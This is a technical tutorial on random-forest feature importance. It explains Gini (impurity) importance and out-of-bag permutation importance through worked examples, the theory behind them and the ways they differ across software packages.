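# Permutation importance and Gini importance in random forests

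## Random forests, out-of-bag data and the meaning of importance

A random forest predicts an outcome, called the response, from a set of input variables, called features. It grows several hundred decision trees, each on a different random draw of the data, and combines their predictions by a vote or an average. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001), and researchers in genetics, medicine and ecology quickly adopted it. Forests often predict well, but they contain too many trees for anyone to see by inspection which features mattered, so users rely on two summary scores. Gini importance, also called mean decrease in impurity, is the total reduction in impurity from a feature's splits, measured on the training data. Permutation importance, also called mean decrease in accuracy, is the rise in prediction error when a feature's values are shuffled. The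 two scores can rank the same features quite differently. Explaining why requires knowing how a tree picks its splits, which observations are left out of its training data, and what people might mean when they call a feature important.

### How a tree chooses a split

Random forests grow their trees with a modified version of CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published in 1984. A tree starts with all its training observations in one node, the root. The algorithm searches the possible yes/no questions about each feature and splits the node using the one that makes the responses within the two children as uniform as possible. For a numeric feature, the question is whether the value is below some threshold; for a categorical feature, it is whether the category belongs to some subset. The algorithm then repeats the search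 in each child. Each final node, or leaf, predicts the majority class of its observations or, for a numeric response, their mean response.

"Best" requires a measure of how mixed a node is. For classes the usual choice is Gini impurity. If a share $p_k$ of the observations in node $t$ belongs to class $k$, then

$$G(t) = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

With two classes this is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 for a pure node and 0.5 for an evenly mixed one. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, offer a plain reading: guess the class of a randomly chosen observation by drawing a label in the node's own proportions, and $G(t)$ is the chance of guessing wrong. For a numeric response the impurity is the variance $V(t)$, the average squared distance between the responses in the node and their mean, $\bar y_t$. In both cases the algorithm picks the split with the largest impurity decrease,

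$$\Delta = I(t) - \frac{N_L}{N_t}\,I(t_L) - \frac{N_R}{N_t}\,I(t_R),$$

where $I$ stands for either impurity, $N_t$ is the number of observations in the node, and $L$ and $R$ mark the two children. The two measures are closer than they look. Code two classes as 0 and 1, and the variance becomes $p(1-p)$, exactly half the Gini impurity, so both criteria choose the same splits. The name "Gini importance" therefore does little harm when people use it for regression forests, where no Gini index enters at all.

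*Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014) includes a toy data set small enough to work through by hand. It has ten observations, two of class c1 and eight of class c2, and three features with values 0 or 1. The Gini impurity at the root is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

| Split on | Child with value 0 | Child with value 1 | Weighted impurity of children | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 c1, 3 c2 | 0 c1, 5 c2 | 0.240 | 0.080 |
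| X2 | 2 c1, 4 c2 | 0 c1, 4 c2 | 0.267 | 0.053 |
| X3 | 1 c1, 5 c2 | 1 c1, 3 c2 | 0.317 | 0.003 |

The tree splits on X1. One child is then pure, and a split on X2 separates the classes completely in the other. Counting misclassified observations would not have helped choose the root split, since each of the three splits leaves two errors. How much a split lowers impurity also depends heavily on the order of the splits. A split on X2 lowers impurity by 0.053 at the root, but by 0.48 within the five-observation node that the split on X1 creates.

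No split ever raises impurity. For the variance, the decrease works out to

$$\Delta = \frac{N_L N_R}{N_t^2}\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2,$$

which is zero only when the two children have exactly the same mean. Louppe proves a parallel result for training error: any split whatever leaves it equal or lower. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one observation fits its training data perfectly, noise included. So a noise feature, one that carries no information about the response, will still collect positive impurity decreases whenever a tree happens to split on it. Improvement on the training data is weak evidence that a feature matters, and one would like to check it against observations the tree has not used.

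### From one tree to a forest

A random forest adds randomness in two places. It grows each tree on a separate bootstrap sample of $n$ draws, with replacement, from the $n$ training observations. At each node, it searches for the best split only among a random subset of the $p$ features, whose size is called mtry. In the R package that Liaw and Wiener (2002) describe in *Classification and Regression by randomForest*, mtry defaults to $\sqrt p$ for classification and $p/3$ for regression. Setting mtry to $p$ gives bagging, Breiman's 1996 method, in which only the data vary from tree to tree. The algorithm does not prune the trees, so they overfit individually, and averaging is supposed to correct for this.

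Hiding features from the split search sounds like a strange way to improve a predictor. Breiman's justification is a bound on the forest's error,

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2},$$

where $s$, the strength, measures how far the trees' votes for the right class exceed those for the best wrong one on average, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. The bound is loose, as Breiman admitted, but it makes the trade visible. Weaker trees can make a better forest if they make different mistakes. On a data set of 214 glass fragments, single trees misclassified 36.9% of unseen fragments and the forest 20.6%. Accuracy was not very sensitive to mtry: across Breiman's data sets, trying a single random feature at each node and trying several gave error rates that differed by less than 1% on average.

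Importance scores are more likely to depend on mtry, because it sets how many features the algorithm considers at each split. At mtry = 1, the algorithm draws the feature at random and chooses only where to cut. At mtry = $p$, it always uses the feature that gives the best split, so a feature that is almost as good may hardly appear in the forest.

### Out-of-bag observations

Sampling with replacement leaves some observations out of each tree. A single draw misses a given observation with probability $1-1/n$, and the $n$ draws are independent, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-1/n)^n$. The logarithm of this is

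$$n\ln\!\left(1-\frac1n\right) = -1-\frac{1}{2n}-\frac{1}{3n^2}-\cdots,$$

which tends to −1 as $n$ grows. The probability therefore tends to $e^{-1}$, about 36.8%. It gets there quickly: 34.9% at $n=10$ and 36.6% at $n=100$. These are the tree's out-of-bag observations. The in-bag sample contains the other 63.2%, some of them several times over. Seen from the other side, any one observation is out of bag for about 184 trees in a forest of 500. Some forests instead draw $a$ observations without replacement, and then the out-of-bag share is simply $1-a/n$.

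The left-out observations provide a test set for free. To compute the forest's out-of-bag error, take each observation in turn, collect predictions only from the trees that did not train on it, combine them by vote or average, and compare the result with the true response. For classification the error is the share of wrong votes. For regression it is

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{OOB}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(y_i-\hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{OOB}}\right)^2,$$

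with $\hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{OOB}}$ the average of those trees' predictions for observation $i$. Liaw and Wiener ran a forest of 500 trees on the glass data and got an out-of-bag error of 19.2%. Ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, which require a hundred forests, gave 20.1% on average.

Out-of-bag error can also be computed per tree, by testing each tree on its own out-of-bag observations and averaging the error rates over trees. Breiman's 36.9% for single trees is such an average. It describes a typical tree and can be much higher than the forest's error. The usual form of permutation importance starts from the per-tree error rates.

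Only about a third of the trees vote on any one observation out-of-bag, so the out-of-bag error estimate is too high in a small forest. Breiman advised adding trees well past the point where test error settles, and considered the estimate unbiased from there on, but it can still be too high in small samples with balanced classes and many weak features. For importance scores, the main advantage of out-of-bag data is that each tree is tested on observations it wasn't trained on. Adele Cutler, who wrote the original software with Breiman, justifies bootstrapping in her lecture slides, *Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, by pointing to the out-of-bag data, which yield both an error estimate and variable importance.

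### Four questions about importance

Liaw and Wiener call importance "a difficult concept to define in general", because a feature may matter only through its interactions with others. It is also difficult to define because people use the same ranking to try to answer different questions. They may want to know what this forest relies on, how well a feature predicts the response on its own, what it adds once the other features are known, or whether it causes the response.

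An example about hospitals shows the difference. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, take it from a study by Silber and Rosenbaum. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality. This doesn't show that the complications explain the deaths, because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. Among patients with similar severity of illness, the association disappears.

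Marginal importance concerns whether a feature $X_j$ and the outcome $Y$ are dependent, and conditional importance concerns whether they remain dependent given all the other features, $X_{-j}$. Suppose a forest predicts mortality from the complication rate and the severity of illness. The complication rate is informative on its own, so its marginal importance is high, but it adds little or nothing once severity is known, so its conditional importance is close to zero. The complication rate is a proxy feature here, because it has no effect of its own but is correlated with a feature that does.

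Which features the fitted forest relies on is a separate question. With two features and mtry = 1, about half the nodes can split only on the complication rate, so the trees will use it as a stand-in for severity. Shuffling that column makes this forest's predictions worse, but it would not affect a better forest that had learned to use severity alone. It therefore seems to us too simple to classify permutation importance as "marginal", as Strobl and colleagues do.

 

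Their own argument is that shuffling a feature breaks its link with the response and also its links with all the other features, so a score of zero is guaranteed only if the feature is independent of both. A positive score can therefore reflect nothing more than correlation with another feature. Independence is sufficient for a zero score but not necessary, because the forest that uses severity alone gives every other feature a score of zero, even one correlated with severity. How far a real forest falls short of that ideal depends on the data and on mtry.

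A predictor can also have conditional importance without marginal importance. For example, if the response is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, knowing one flip doesn't help predict the response, but knowing both determines it. Strobl and colleagues cite genetic work by Lunetta and co-authors in which forests were more efficient than one-at-a-time tests at finding markers that act through interactions.

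Breiman observed the overlap problem in the paper that introduced shuffling. On diabetes data with eight features, shuffling ranked feature 2 first, followed by features 8 and 6. A forest using only feature 2 had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% using all eight. Adding feature 8 to feature 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Because feature 8 carried some of the same information as feature 2, it scored well but added almost nothing to a forest that already used feature 2.

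Whether that makes the high score a mistake depends on the purpose. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, give the example of predicting house prices from the number of rooms and the floor area. Because these features overlap, someone looking for unique contributions should discount both, but someone who only wants useful predictors should not. They nevertheless propose one minimum requirement, that a feature score zero exactly when it is independent of the response given the other features. Verdinelli and Wasserman, whose axioms they discuss, want a score that ignores correlation between features. Under the conditional requirement, two identical columns both score zero because neither adds anything to the other, even if losing both would ruin the predictions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule this case out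 by assumption, but near-duplicates are common in practice.

The meaning of an importance score also depends on what the feature is important to. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm across repeated training samples, and to the best possible prediction function for the population. A score from a single forest directly measures only the first. All such scores also depend on the measure of error. For example, if a feature affects only the spread of the response and not its mean, the best predictor under squared error does not use it, even though the feature and the response are dependent.

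Causal importance is the kind that both scores are least able to measure. The conditional view is right in the hospital case because the data include severity. Without that column, the complication rate would become conditionally important too, even though the causes of death would be the same.

### Where the two scores came from

Importance scores for trees predate random forests. Ishwaran (2007), in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests*, traces them to CART, which used surrogate splits. A surrogate is the split on another feature that best reproduces the division made by the tree's own split. The 1984 CART score summed the impurity decreases of these surrogates, so a feature that was almost chosen to split a node still got credit. Gini importance in forests also sums impurity decreases, but only over the splits the trees actually make.

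Breiman introduced shuffling in his 2001 paper, which reported the percentage increase in misclassification after permuting each feature in the out-of-bag data. He called the approach "only a beginning". Breiman and Cutler's Fortran programs then offered both permutation and Gini importance, and Breiman's notice *Random Forests (by Leo Breiman) is available under GNU license* (2002) announced free software with "facilities for measuring variable importance" and an interface to R. By the end of 2002, Liaw and Wiener's package computed four importance measures for classification and one for regression.

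Biologists were already using forest importances to filter genomic data by the time theoretical work appeared. Ishwaran found the permutation score too complex to analyse in detail and instead studied a simpler substitute, which sends an observation left or right at random once it reaches a split on the feature in question.

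## How Gini importance is computed

The split search computes an impurity decrease for every candidate split, so Gini importance needs only some extra bookkeeping and costs next to nothing. At each split, the algorithm multiplies the decrease by the share of the tree's in-bag observations that reached the node, and credits the product to the splitting feature. It then sums each feature's credits over the tree and averages the sums over the forest:

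$$\mathrm{Imp}(X_j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{b=1}^{T}\;\sum_{\substack{t\,\in\,\text{tree } b\\ j_t=j}}\frac{N_t}{n}\,\Delta_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $j_t$ is the feature that splits node $t$, $N_t$ is the number of in-bag observations in the node (counting repeats), $n$ is the size of the bootstrap sample and $\Delta_t$ is the impurity decrease. The calculation does not use out-of-bag observations.

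The weight $N_t/n$ limits the influence of small nodes. A node containing two observations of different classes has the maximum impurity of 0.5, and any feature that separates them removes all of it. In a sample of 1,000, that split adds only 0.001 to the feature's importance. But a fully grown tree can have many such nodes, and their contributions add up.

### One tree worked by hand

Suppose a tree trains on ten observations, five of class A and five of class B. The root's Gini impurity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A split on X1 sends four As to one child and the remaining A and all five Bs to the other. The first child is pure. The second has impurity 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.278 and holds six of the ten observations, so its weighted impurity is 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167. The split therefore lowers the impurity by 0.5 − 0.167 = 0.333. A split on X2 then separates the last A from the Bs.

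| Node | Contents | Split on | Decrease within node | Share of observations | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 5 A, 5 B | X1 | 0.333 | 10/10 | 0.333 |
| Second child | 1 A, 5 B | X2 | 0.278 | 6/10 | 0.167 |

The two scores sum to 0.5, the root impurity. This always happens when the leaves are pure. Each node below the root enters the sum once with a minus sign, as a child, and once with a plus sign if the tree splits it further, so everything cancels except the root and the leaves:

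$$\sum_j \mathrm{Imp}(X_j) = I(\text{root})-\sum_{\text{leaves }\ell}\frac{N_\ell}{n}\,I(\ell)$$

Dividing by the total gives the normalised scores, 2/3 for X1 and 1/3 for X2.

A regression tree's scores sum to the variance of the response minus the tree's mean squared error on its training data (Scornet, 2020, *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*). Dividing that sum by the variance therefore gives the training $R^2$. In a tree with one observation per leaf, this $R^2$ is always 1, whether or not the features are useful. *Understanding Random Forests* reports a simulation of 120 observations with a two-class response unrelated to any of five features. The forest's scores for the five features still summed to the full uncertainty of the response, and none was close to zero.

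How a tree divides the total depends on the order of its splits. In the earlier ten-observation example, X1 and X2 together separated the classes completely, so whichever comes first, the tree has 0.320 to divide:

| First split on | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| X2 | 0.267 | 0.053 |
| Average of the two trees | 0.173 | 0.147 |

In both trees, the feature used second gets most of the importance because it completes the separation that the first feature began. Suppose every tree trains on these ten observations. With mtry = 2, each tree can choose between the two features and splits on X1 first, so X2 scores three times as high as X1. With mtry = 1, chance decides which feature comes first, and X1 scores higher than X2.

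### What the software returns

The Python library scikit-learn and the R packages randomForest and ranger all compute this sum, but on different scales.

| Software | Scale | X1 and X2 in the worked tree |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | Shares that sum to 1 | 0.667 and 0.333 |
| randomForest | Decrease times number of observations | 3.33 and 1.67 |
| ranger | Decrease times number of observations | 3.33 and 1.67 |

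The R packages weight each decrease by $N_t$ instead of $N_t/n$ and do not normalise the scores. randomForest reports them in a column called MeanDecreaseGini for classification and IncNodePurity for regression, where they are reductions in the sum of squared errors. ranger computes the scores only if the user sets its importance option to "impurity". Unnormalised scores grow with the sample size and, in regression, with the square of the response's scale, so expressing house prices in cents instead of euros multiplies every score by 10,000. Raw scores from different data sets are therefore not comparable. Normalised scores avoid this problem, but they sum to 1 even when no feature is related to the response, so ten noise features would average 0.1 each.

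scikit-learn normalises each tree's scores before averaging them, which can matter when trees are shallow. Suppose a forest has two trees with one split each, and X1 lowers the impurity by 0.4 in the first while X2 lowers it by 0.1 in the second. scikit-learn gives both features 0.5. Averaging first and normalising afterwards gives 0.8 and 0.2. In fully grown classification trees the difference is small, because every tree divides roughly the same total.

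Differences in default settings probably matter more. For regression, mtry defaults to about $\sqrt p$ in ranger, $p$ in scikit-learn and $p/3$ in randomForest. scikit-learn also keeps splitting down to single observations, whereas the R packages stop at nodes of about five. Two analysts using default settings in different packages can therefore get different importance scores from the same regression data.

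### What the score estimates with totally randomised trees

The formula describes what the trees did with one sample. *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) gave the first precise answer to whether Gini importance also estimates anything about the population. To make the problem tractable, the paper assumes that all features and the response are categorical and that the numbers of trees and observations are infinite. Its "totally randomised" trees create one child for each value of the splitting feature, so no branch uses the same feature twice. The algorithm picks the splitting feature at random (mtry = 1) and stops only when a branch has used every feature.

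Their main result measures impurity by entropy, $H(Y)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}(X;Y)$ is the average drop in the entropy of $Y$ from learning $X$, and $\mathrm{MI}(X;Y\mid B)$ is the average further drop when one already knows the features in a set $B$. With $p$ features in all, the importance of $X_j$ is

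$$\mathrm{Imp}(X_j)=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}}\,\frac{1}{p-k}\sum_{\substack{B\subseteq X_{-j}\\|B|=k}}\mathrm{MI}(X_j;Y\mid B)$$

The weight is the probability that a branch uses exactly the features in $B$, in any order, and then $X_j$. Each of the $k!$ orders has probability $\frac1p\cdot\frac1{p-1}\cdots\frac1{p-k}$. The sets of a given size $k$ together have weight $1/p$. Equivalently, the weighted sum is the average information that $X_j$ adds to the features ahead of it when all the features are put in random order.

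The term for $k=0$ is the marginal importance of $X_j$, and the term for $k=p-1$ is its conditional importance given all the other features. The score averages the terms for all values of $k$ from $0$ to $p-1$. A proxy feature therefore gets a positive score because it is informative by itself, but a lower one than if it were also informative given the other features.

The scores add up to the information that all the features jointly carry about the response. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information to any set of the others. Adding irrelevant features to the data does not change the other scores. The formula also holds for Gini impurity and variance, with the expected impurity decrease in place of the mutual information. It gives the averages of 0.173 for X1 and 0.147 for X2 in the ten-observation example.

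The earlier coin-flip example, known as exclusive-or, shows how the formula credits interactions. The first flip adds no information about the response, and the second adds the full bit:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(X_1)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MI}(X_1;Y)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MI}(X_1;Y\mid X_2)=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac12$$

By symmetry, X2 also gets half a bit. These values are averages over the trees. In each tree, the flip used for the first split gets nothing, and the other gets the whole bit.

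An ordinary forest may not come close to this. With mtry above 1, the algorithm compares the features' impurity decreases before it splits, and at the root neither flip offers a decrease beyond chance. If the data contain many other features, one of them will probably show a larger decrease by chance, and a tree can use up its observations splitting on noise before it has split on both flips. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error of greedily grown trees for this function when only a few of many features matter. Researchers had observed the weakness before but had not formally proved it.

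### How ordinary forests depart from the formula

When mtry is above 1, strong features crowd weaker ones out of the splits near the root, an effect known as masking. *Understanding Random Forests* measures it on a seven-segment digit display, where the response is one of ten equally likely digits and each feature records whether one segment is lit. Ensembles of 10,000 trees trained on the ten digits gave these scores, in bits:

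| Segment | Formula | mtry = 1 | mtry = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.412 | 0.414 | 0.306 |
| Upper left | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.799 |
| Upper right | 0.531 | 0.532 | 0.475 |
| Middle | 0.542 | 0.543 | 0.412 |
| Lower left | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Lower right | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.120 |
| Bottom | 0.372 | 0.368 | 0.372 |
| Sum | 3.321 | 3.321 | 3.321 |

At mtry = 1, the simulation matches the formula almost exactly. At mtry = 7, only the upper-left and lower-left segments split the root, because they divide the ten digits most evenly, into groups of six and four. Their scores rise, and since the total is fixed at $\log_2 10$, the scores of most other segments fall. The upper-right segment also overtakes the middle one, and the bottom segment overtakes the top one.

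Masking can reduce a feature's score to zero. If X1 determines the response and X2 is a slightly noisy copy of it, the two score almost the same at mtry = 1. At mtry = 2, X1 always splits the root, the children are pure, and X2 scores zero although it is nearly as informative. Adding an irrelevant third feature while keeping mtry at 2 restores some of X2's score, because X2 is then sometimes compared only with the irrelevant feature. So when mtry is greater than 1, a zero score does not imply that a feature is irrelevant, and the scores of relevant features depend on how many irrelevant ones are in the data.

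CART's binary splits are a second departure from the theory. A feature with many values can split the same branch several times, so its score also depends on how many values it has. This problem disappears for features with two values, and with unlimited data an ordinary forest at mtry = 1 fits the theory. But real samples are finite, so even irrelevant features get positive scores, and those with many possible splits tend to get higher scores.

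Setting mtry = 1 is still not the obvious choice, because a finite sample cannot provide good estimates of the information in every feature given every set of others. A forest that concentrates on promising splits may be more efficient at estimating the information that matters. *Understanding Random Forests* accepts the resulting bias for this reason. That seems reasonable if the aim is to find a few strong features, but less so if the analyst wants to interpret the sizes of the scores.

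### When the score is a Shapley value

The random-order description of the formula has a counterpart in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a group's earnings by giving each player the average amount by which the earnings rise when that player joins, over all orders of joining. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) treats the features as players and lets a set $S$ of features earn $v(S)=\mathrm{MI}(Y;S)$, the information they jointly carry about the response. The Shapley weights are then identical to those in the 2013 formula, so under the conditions of that result, the entropy version of Gini importance is exactly a Shapley value.

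Game theorists have shown that no other rule has these four properties. The scores add up to the total (efficiency). Two features score the same if they contribute equally to every set of the other features (symmetry). A feature that never contributes scores zero (null player). If a feature is at least as informative about one response as about another, whichever other features are known, its score for the first response is at least as high as its score for the second (strong monotonicity).

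With mtry above 1, efficiency and the null-player property still hold, but the other two properties can fail. Sutera and colleagues construct two responses, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, that depend on the same two binary features. $X_1$ carries 0.091 bits about $Y_1$ by itself and 0.269 given $X_2$, but only 0.002 and 0.243 bits about $Y_2$. Totally randomised trees correctly score $X_1$ higher for $Y_1$ (0.180) than for $Y_2$ (about 0.12). At mtry = 2 the order is reversed, with scores of 0.091 for $Y_1$ and 0.243 for $Y_2$. In the trees for $Y_1$, $X_1$ splits the root and is credited only with the information it carries by itself. In the trees for $Y_2$, $X_2$ is slightly better at the root, so $X_1$ splits second and is credited with the larger conditional amount.

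Shapley's axioms therefore do not justify the scores of a default forest. Some evidence suggests that the practical difference is small. Sutera and colleagues used the digit display to compare Gini importance with SAGE, a method that estimates Shapley values for a fitted model's loss. The scores were very similar at mtry = 1 and stayed close as mtry rose. But they applied SAGE to the same forests, and its scores showed the same masking, so the agreement does not mean that either method recovers the information in the data.

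### Variance shares in regression

The categorical theory leaves out continuous features and the greedy choice among them. Scornet analyses both for regression, in the additive model

$$Y=\sum_{j} m_j(X_j)+\varepsilon$$

where the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With no interactions and no dependence, the variance that the features explain is the sum of the terms $\mathrm{Var}[m_j(X_j)]$. Gini importance converges to these terms, one for each feature. In a linear model with coefficients $\alpha_j$ they equal $\alpha_j^2/12$, so for $Y=3X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$ the scores tend to 0.75 and 0.083: a coefficient three times as large earns nine times the score. Permutation importance has the same target here, up to a factor of two.

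In this model, splitting on one feature leaves the variance due to the others unchanged, so the order of splits does not affect the scores in the limit. Every tree therefore has the same limiting scores, and averaging over a forest only reduces sampling error.

The result requires trees that stop early enough to keep many observations in each leaf. Fully grown trees also fit the noise, and their scores sum to the explained variance plus $\sigma^2$. *Just Add Noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) gives the example $Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$, where $X$ is continuous, $Z$ takes two values, and all three terms are independent with variance 1. The two features should get equal scores, but in fully grown trees the normalised scores converge to 2/3 for $X$ and 1/3 for $Z$. This happens because a branch can split on $Z$ only once, so all the noise variance is credited to $X$. The features are independent and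 their effects additive, so full growth alone is enough to make the result fail.

Scornet therefore advises against ever using scores from fully grown trees, which scikit-learn grows by default. The 2013 formula applies to trees that use every feature in every branch. The two results are compatible because, with categorical features and unlimited data, even the deepest leaf holds infinitely many observations. In a real sample, stopping early can also miss interactions between features. *Understanding Random Forests* proves that scores from totally randomised trees stopped at depth $q$ omit every term for what $X_j$ adds to $q$ or more other features. At depth 1, only marginal importance remains, so both exclusive-or features score zero.

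Interactions break the variance decomposition even in trees of the right depth. For $Y=4\alpha X_1X_2+\varepsilon$, a split on either feature is equally good at the root, and Scornet shows that the feature used second gets the higher score. Two equally optimal trees can differ by $\alpha^2/16$ in the score they give X1, about 8% of the explainable variance. Averaging over many trees makes the scores of X1 and X2 equal again, since the two features play the same role in the model. When interacting features play different roles, this symmetry is absent, and Scornet regards their separate importances as ill-defined. Shapley's rule would define them by averaging over all orders of the features, but it is a convention for sharing credit, and a forest with mtry above 1 does not follow it.

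Correlation has a similar effect, which can be much larger. Suppose $Y=X_1+X_2+\alpha X_3+\varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are either both below one half or both above it, and otherwise vary independently. Their correlation is 0.75. The theory determines only their combined score, 0.292. A tree that splits on $X_1$ before $X_2$ gives $X_1$ a score of 0.271 and $X_2$ a score of 0.021. Splitting on $X_2$ first swaps these scores. $X_3$ is independent of both and scores $\alpha^2/12$ in either case.

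## How out-of-bag permutation importance is computed

Permutation importance takes no account of how a tree chose its splits. It depends only on the tree's predictions for its out-of-bag observations, before and after a shuffle of one feature. For a feature $X_j$ and a single tree, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the out-of-bag observations down the tree and record the error.
2. Shuffle the values of $X_j$ among those observations, leaving the response and the other features as they are.
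3. Run the altered observations down the same tree and record the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

The importance of $X_j$ is the average difference over the $T$ trees in the forest:

$$\mathrm{PI}(X_j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{b=1}^{T}\left(\mathrm{err}_b^{(j)}-\mathrm{err}_b\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_b$ is tree $b$'s error on its out-of-bag observations and $\mathrm{err}_b^{(j)}$ is its error after the shuffle. The error is the share of misclassified observations for classification and the mean squared error for regression. The shuffled column contains the same values, so any loss of accuracy comes from having them in the wrong rows.

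### Two trees worked by hand

Suppose a tree splits first on whether X1 is below 5 and predicts class A if it is. Otherwise it splits on X2, predicting A for the value 0 and B for the value 1. The tree has eight out-of-bag observations:

| Row | X1 | X2 | True class | Prediction | Shuffled X1 | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A | A | 7 | B |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A | A | 9 | B |
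| 3 | 1 | 1 | A | A | 4 | A |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | B | B | 3 | A |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | B | B | 6 | B |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | B | B | 8 | B |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | A | A | 1 | A |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | B | A | 2 | A |

The tree gets 7 of the 8 rows right before the shuffle and 4 after it, so its error rises from 0.125 to 0.5, a difference of 0.375. Suppose the forest has a second tree that never splits on X1. Shuffling X1 cannot change that tree's predictions, so its difference is 0. The forest's score for X1 is then (0.375 + 0)/2 = 0.1875.

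Rows 7 and 8 contribute nothing, because the tree predicts A for them regardless of X1. In general, a shuffle affects only the rows that reach a split on the feature. Ishwaran points out that the amount of data falls exponentially with depth in a tree, so features that split near the root usually score highest. Splits on other features still use the true values, which helps keep noise features from looking important. Ishwaran's simplified version instead sends an observation on a random path from the first split on the feature down to a leaf. A noise feature that happens to split near the root can then look important in that tree, because the random path also randomizes the useful splits below it.

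### Negative scores and random variation

A shuffle can also improve a tree's predictions. If a tree splits on a noise feature and gets 5 of 8 rows right, a lucky shuffle might give it 6, for a difference of −0.125. These gains and losses roughly cancel over many trees, so a noise feature's score ends up close to zero, either above or below it. Ishwaran therefore treats features with zero or negative scores as not predictive. The size of a negative score has no further meaning, so a feature at −0.01 is not less useful than one at −0.001. Gini importance can't identify noise features this way because it is never negative.

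Scores also change with the random seed, which determines the bootstrap samples, the features available at each split and the shuffles. The shuffles alone can change a single tree's score a lot. The difference for X1 in the table ranges from 0 to 0.75 depending on the shuffle, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The average over 500 such trees has a standard deviation of 0.007. Liaw and Wiener advise growing many trees to get stable importances. In their experience, the scores vary from run to run but the ranking is quite stable.

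Adding trees does not reduce the variation in importance scores between samples. One tree's out-of-bag observations are in-bag for other trees, and all of them come from the same data set. If a noise feature is associated with the response by chance in that data set, the association will appear in both the in-bag and the out-of-bag observations of many trees. The feature can then keep a positive score regardless of the number of trees or the seed.

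### Forest votes and the voting-records example

In the original version, published in 2001, Breiman also shuffled the feature separately for each tree, but he saved the resulting predictions until the forest was complete. He then took the most common out-of-bag vote for each observation, compared it with the true class, and reported the percentage increase in the forest's misclassification rate.

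The difference matters for observations that the forest classifies by a wide margin. In *Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, Cutler gives the example of an observation that is out of bag for 339 trees, of which 283 vote for class 1 and 56 for class 2. If class 1 is correct, a shuffle could make 113 of the correct votes wrong and class 1 would still win by 170 to 169. Breiman's original score would not change for this observation, but the per-tree score would count all 113 changed votes, which raise the share of trees that misclassify it from 17% to 50%.

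Breiman's best-known example uses the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. In a forest of 1,000 trees, shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, far more than shuffling any other vote did. Breiman then grew a forest using only that vote, and its test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

Tripling an error of about 4% raises it to only about 12%, so the forest still classified most members correctly with the fourth vote scrambled, presumably because its trees also split on other votes that follow party lines. The other 15 votes are therefore informative about party, although they add almost nothing once the fourth is known. The tripling also doesn't measure how well a forest trained without the fourth vote would do, since such a forest could rely more on the others.

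Percentage increases also depend on the starting error. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 20% to 40% are both 100% increases, but the first is a difference of 1 percentage point and the second is a difference of 20.

Breiman's 2001 paper describes permutation importance in terms of "the plurality of out-of-bag class votes", which is a property of the forest. SAS's documentation, *Breiman's Method*, also states that he used the loss of the entire forest, and adds that authors now generally compute the importance for each tree and average the results. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, instead attribute the per-tree average to Breiman's paper, though they note that it contains no formula.

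### Margins, classes, single cases and scaled scores

According to SAS, Breiman and Cutler abandoned misclassification error in 2003 because it was too volatile with many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. In Cutler's example the margin is (283 − 56)/339 = 0.67. If a shuffle turns 20 correct votes into wrong ones, the margin falls to 0.55, although the forest's prediction stays the same. With two classes, the margin equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong votes, so the loss of margin is twice the rise in that share. With more classes this need not hold, because votes lost to the wrong class with the most votes lower the margin more than votes scattered among the others.

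A class-specific score uses only the out-of-bag observations of one class. In the worked tree, permuting the feature reduces the number of correct predictions from 4 to 2 among the four class A rows, a drop in accuracy of 0.5, and from 3 to 2 among the four class B rows, a drop of 0.25. The overall drop of 0.375 is the average of the two, weighted by class size. This weighting can hide a feature that matters for a rare class. If 1% of observations belong to that class, a feature that detects all of them can lower the overall error by at most one percentage point.

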